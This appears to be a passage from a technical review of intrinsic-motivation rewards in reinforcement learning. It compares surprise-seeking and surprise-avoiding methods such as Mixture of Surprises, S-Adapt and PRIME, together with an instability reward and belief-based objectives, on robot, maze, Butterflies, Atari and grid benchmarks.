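To avoid the difficulty of training two policies against each other, Zhao and colleagues use one network, which receives the current state and a skill vector of 64 numbers. In the first half of each episode, these numbers lie between 0 and 1 and the agent earns a reward for surprise. In the second half, they lie between −1 and 0 and the reward changes sign. The skill vector indicates which reward is in force, so the network can learn a separate set of behaviours for each.

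The method measures surprise by distance. A second network turns each pair of successive states into a point, and the reward is

r = ± log(1 + average distance to the nearest other points).

A transition counts as surprising if it lies far from its neighbours in the sample. When Zhao and colleagues drew the skill vectors for both modes from the same range, the network could no longer distinguish the modes and performed worse on a simulated walker.

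Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a standard benchmark with three simulated robots and four tasks for each. An agent first practises for two million steps without a task, then trains for 100,000 steps on the task's reward. The benchmark therefore measures how well the early practice prepares an agent for later tasks, not how it behaves on intrinsic reward alone. The natural comparison is CIC, the surprise-seeking method they modified. The table averages the published scores over each robot's four tasks, with 12 runs per task.

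| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Surprises | 791 | 676 | 150 |
| CIC (seeks surprise only) | 783 | 524 | 145 |
| RND | 554 | 648 | 102 |
| Adversarial Surprise (better of its two policies) | 579 | 420 | 141 |

The mixture beat CIC by 6 percent on the benchmark's main summary score, with most of the improvement coming from the quadruped. Adversarial Surprise did much worse here than in its original tests, but these robots move deterministically and face no outside disturbance that a Control policy could remove.

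It isn't clear what the surprise-avoiding mode contributes. On the quadruped, before any training on tasks, the surprise-seeking skills scored 767 for standing and 370 for running, while the surprise-avoiding skills scored 110 and 45. Giving the surprise-seeking mode 60 percent of each episode instead of half raised the walker's running score from 531 to 599. The best evidence for the surprise-avoiding mode comes from a test that added random disturbances to the walker's actions on 30 percent of steps. CIC's performance dropped, while the mixture's hardly changed.

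In Doom, the mixture beat a version that only avoided surprise by 510 to 462 in *DefendTheLine* and by 63,497 to 51,793 in *TakeCover*. Zhao and colleagues list no Doom scores for a version that only sought surprise, so it's unclear whether the mixture would beat that version too.

The fixed schedule is the method's main weakness, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a household robot that does routine chores but may one day have to put out a fire. If the fire started in the first half of an episode, the robot would still be looking for surprises. They also tried switching modes based on the network's uncertainty about future reward. This raised the quadruped's walking score from 635 to 758 but lowered its standing score from 911 to 869, and the switching threshold needed tuning.

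### S-Adapt: choosing a direction for each episode

Hugessen and colleagues let the agent find out which direction suits its environment. Their method, S-Adapt, uses a bandit, an algorithm that chooses repeatedly among a few options and learns from the payoff of each. Before every episode, the bandit decides whether the agent will earn log p(s) or −log p(s). After episode m, it receives the feedback

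f_m = |H_m − H_rand| / |H_rand|,

where H_m is the entropy of the density fitted to that episode's states, and H_rand is the average for an agent that acts at random. A random agent doesn't respond to what it sees, so Hugessen and colleagues treat a large departure from its entropy, up or down, as a sign of control.

Suppose the random agent's entropy is 40 bits. If the agent ends at 30 bits when it avoids surprise and at 44 when it seeks surprise, the feedback is 0.25 for avoiding and 0.10 for seeking, so the bandit will mostly choose avoiding. The bandit also adds a bonus of √(log t / N) to each option, where t is the number of choices so far and N is the number of times it has chosen that option, so it occasionally retries the option it has chosen less.

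Berseth and colleagues' relative entropy gap adds the two differences from a random agent, while S-Adapt compares their sizes and picks the larger.

Hugessen and colleagues built two tasks to test the method. In *Maze*, nothing moves except the agent, which has to find a single goal. In *Butterflies*, the agent catches butterflies that fly about at random and disappear when caught, which makes later states less varied. They also used Tetris, and ran each method with five seeds. None of the intrinsically motivated agents received the task score.

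| Environment | Direction S-Adapt settled on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Seek surprise | Found the goal consistently |
| Butterflies, 32 by 32 cells | Avoid surprise | Caught more than half the butterflies |
| Butterflies, 10 by 10 cells | Seek surprise | Avoided the butterflies |
| Tetris | Avoid surprise | Survived to the end of the episode |

The third row shows the limit of the feedback rule. On the small map, even a random agent catches most of the butterflies, so catching the rest changes the entropy no more than avoiding them does. The same happened when the researchers filled the large map with butterflies. S-Adapt picks the direction in which the agent can differ most from random behaviour, which may not be the direction a person would find useful.

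S-Adapt had mixed results on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. In Freeway and Breakout, it scored about as well as an agent trained on the game score. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, the score had little to do with entropy, so neither raising nor lowering it was likely to help much. On the original Atari version of Freeway, which uses images, S-Adapt did slightly better than an agent that always sought surprise but worse than one trained on the score.

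With only one choice per episode, an agent that spends part of an episode in a quiet corridor and part in a busy room also has to treat both the same way. Hugessen and colleagues suggest adapting within an episode as future work.

### PRIME: one reward for both directions

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, argue that no switch is necessary. Their method, PRIME, aims to maximize

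I(θ; S′ | s, a, D) − λ·E[H(S′ | s, a, θ)].

θ stands for the unknown rules of the environment, S′ for the next state, and D for the data so far. Elmoznino and colleagues split surprise into these two terms, where the first is information about the rules and the second is the randomness that remains once the rules are known. PRIME rewards the first and penalizes the second with weight λ, so the two don't cancel as log p and −log p do.

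The coin from earlier, which is either fair or two-headed, shows how an agent can switch from seeking surprise to avoiding it under the same formula. The first toss gives 0.31 bits of information and has 0.5 bits of randomness, so with λ = 0.5 it is worth 0.31 − 0.25 = 0.06 bits, and the agent tosses the coin. Once a tail has shown that the coin is fair, another toss is worth −0.5 bits, so the agent stops.

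An agent that has learned the rules would then behave much like one with the certainty reward, avoiding or stopping random movement but ignoring predictable change.

The reward that the agent actually receives is an approximation:

r = V_epi − λ·log(1 + [V_ale − α·V_ahead]₊ / σ₀²).

- V_epi stands in for information about the rules. It is the larger of two estimates, one from disagreement among an ensemble of five networks and one from visit counts.
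- V_ale estimates how much the outcome varies at random.
- V_ahead estimates how much there is still to learn over the next four steps. Subtracting it reduces the penalty for passing through a noisy place on the way to an informative one. The brackets with the plus sign turn negative values into zero.
- α and σ₀² are constants that set the weight of the look-ahead and the scale of the penalty.

PRIME updates the networks and estimates that define its reward every 1,000 steps. Between updates they stay fixed, so the reward depends only on the state and action, as standard learning algorithms assume. Furutanpey and Dustdar criticize S-Adapt for changing its reward during training. This seems too harsh, since S-Adapt's policy receives the bandit's choice and the density's parameters as inputs, so its actions can depend on which reward applies.

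### What PRIME's experiments show

Furutanpey and Dustdar rebuilt the small versions of *Maze* and *Butterflies* (six butterflies). They ran each method 15 times with the same settings on both tasks. The comparison methods include RND, which rewards unfamiliar states, and a reward for disagreement among several learned models. "Peak" means the best average over 20 consecutive episodes.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Butterflies, peak | Maze success, peak |
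|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | – | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 3.94 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 2.99 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 4.32 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 5.01 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task score | 4.11 | 5.66 | 0.93 |

SMiRL fails in the maze, and disagreement does worse than random on the butterflies. PRIME and RND both handle the two tasks, though RND is older and simpler. RND catches slightly fewer butterflies than PRIME but does better in the maze, where its peak performance was perfect in all 15 runs. The two tasks therefore don't show that an agent needs a reward designed for both directions.

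SMiRL's 2.71 butterflies per episode is also not far above the 2.45 caught by a policy that walks to the centre of the map and stays there. Training on *Butterflies* lasted 250,000 steps, compared with ten million in Hugessen and colleagues' experiments, so SMiRL may have had too little time to learn. The researchers chose one set of PRIME settings for the two tasks together but left the rival methods at their published settings.

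Most of PRIME's machinery did little in these tests. The five networks learned from shared targets and came to agree, so their disagreement shrank to about 10⁻⁷. The visit-count estimate was at least a thousand times larger by the end of training, which means that the agent was in effect following a count-based novelty bonus:

V_epi = κγ²·tanh²(1/√(N + 1)),

where N is the number of earlier visits, κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. This gives 0.23 on the first visit and 0.004 on the hundredth, before scaling. Using one network instead of five reduced the catch only from 3.47 to 3.29.

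Furutanpey and Dustdar justify the count bonus by showing that it is an upper bound on information gain, but an upper bound can stay high when there is nothing to learn. In Viteri and colleagues' alarm example, a closely related count bonus led the agent to skip the informative action, though their proof doesn't cover PRIME's exact formula.

The choice of what to count matters even more. The counter records the agent's row and column, its action and the number of butterflies still alive, but not where the butterflies are. Each catch therefore creates 500 new combinations (100 cells times five actions), most of them still rare. This gives the agent a reason to catch butterflies even without a reward for making the world more predictable. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that the falling number of butterflies drives most of the novelty. They defend leaving out the positions by arguing that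 the agent can learn nothing about the rules from random flight. This is sensible, but it means that a person chose what the counter ignores.

The penalty for randomness played a small part. Late in training on *Butterflies*, the random variation averaged 0.0023, so the formula gives a penalty of at most about 0.002, while the count bonus was still 0.006. In 70 percent of the training batches, the look-ahead term removed the penalty. Because caught butterflies don't return, there was also no lasting source of noise to test whether the agent would avoid it. The researchers leave that test to later work.

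PRIME's success in the maze also collapsed. Over the last 20 episodes of training, the agent reached the goal only 4 percent of the time, and the other intrinsic methods declined late in training as well. The theory predicts this, because once the agent knows the maze, it has nothing more to learn there, and it gets no reward for reaching the goal itself. Furutanpey and Dustdar propose saving the agent at its peak and training it further on a task. But their experiment defines the peak in terms of the goal, which is not part of the agent's own reward. They suggest that the fading information reward could signal when a region is fully explored, but they don't show that this identifies the best moment to stop.

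### Rewarding a precarious balance

Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, replace surprise with a measure of instability. Their reward is high in states where a small disturbance would grow quickly if the agent stopped correcting it. For a system with a single variable, it is

r_t = ln(S_t + f²), with S_{t+1} = S_t / (S_t + f²) and S_0 = 1.

Here f is the factor by which a small error grows in one step, and S_t carries information from earlier steps. The reward settles at ln 4, or about 1.39, if errors double at every step, and falls to zero if they halve. An agent lying on the floor therefore gets almost no reward, while one balancing upright keeps getting reward until it falls.

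This avoids the dark room problem because, although the agent may still spend all its time in one position, holding that position takes skill. On four simulated balancing tasks, with ten runs each, agents reached 98 or 99 percent of the full upright height. The best score by any of the four rival methods was 68 percent. With a simple reward for forward speed added, simulated robots learned to hop and run upright instead of scooting along the ground.

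The method requires f and the full state, which Shah and colleagues obtain from the simulator. A robot with only a camera would have to learn both.

### Beliefs about hidden states

S-Adapt and PRIME also work with visible states, so neither tests whether an agent can combine seeking and avoiding surprise when it has to infer hidden states. Adversarial Surprise gave its agents a limited view, but it measured the surprise of images and didn't use beliefs about hidden states.

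Extending PRIME to hidden states would also require deciding whether to add a term for information about the current state. PRIME's formula omits this term because in a fully visible world it would reward the agent for watching random events. But if a particle can leave the view, an agent without the term has no direct reward for finding out where the particle went.

Some later work puts information or beliefs into the reward. The CIG method applies conditional information gain in the latent space of a learned world model. *CIG* (2026) points out that an earlier method, Plan2Explore, scores each planned step without regard to the rest of the plan. CIG is meant for exploration, so it is closer to IC2's exploration policy than to the rewards for control.

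A navigation method in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) rewards the drop in belief entropy directly. For the hidden parameters of the game, the bonus is

β·[H(q_{t−1}) − H(q_t)],

and a similar term covers beliefs about relics on the map. Unlike the KL-based reward, this bonus doesn't pay an agent for shaking two dice and then looking at both. If the agent looks a step after the shake, it first loses 5.17 bits and then gets them back, so it gains nothing overall if β stays the same. The method reduces β from match to match, so the agent investigates early and uses its knowledge later. But it adds the bonus to a task reward, which makes it hard to tell what the bonus would lead an agent to do by itself.

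*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) is the closest test of competing objectives. Its agent lives on a 5-by-5 grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Food appears and disappears at random, and the agent can tell whether a source has food only when standing on it. Elsewhere, the signal about that source is random, with equal odds of indicating food or no food. The agent uses energy at every step and dies when it runs out. It knows the rules of the environment and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so errors in a learned model can't explain the results.

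Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared three objectives:

- **Maximum occupancy** rewards the agent for varying its actions over the long run. A dead agent has only one action left, so it also has a reason to stay alive.
- **Expected free energy** favours clear observations and avoids running out of energy.
- **Empowerment** favours states in which the agent's next five actions have the most influence on what it will observe.

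The maximum-occupancy agent moved between the two food sources and explored less when its energy was low. The other two agents mostly stayed around one source. This makes sense for the free-energy agent, because its two signals contain 2 bits of noise per step when it is away from both corners. Standing on a source removes one of those bits and may also provide food.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers adjusted the randomness of the free-energy agent's choices so that it lived about as long as the maximum-occupancy agent. Under this setting, the maximum-occupancy agent switched between sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the free-energy agent 3.8 times. The empowerment agent was at a disadvantage because its five-move horizon was too short to get from one source to the other, and a longer horizon would have required much more computation.

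An agent can move around more without learning more. The maximum-occupancy agent used its beliefs to plan for survival, but its reward had no term for reducing uncertainty. Viteri and colleagues analysed a version that also rewards unpredictable outcomes, using a five-state example in which one action reveals an unknown rule. Every optimal policy of the kind they considered took that action only a third of the time.

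The agents on the grid had no action that could hold a food source in one condition, as tagging holds a particle. They could only check on the hidden food or go elsewhere, so the experiment can't show whether any of the three objectives would lead an agent to stop hidden things from changing.
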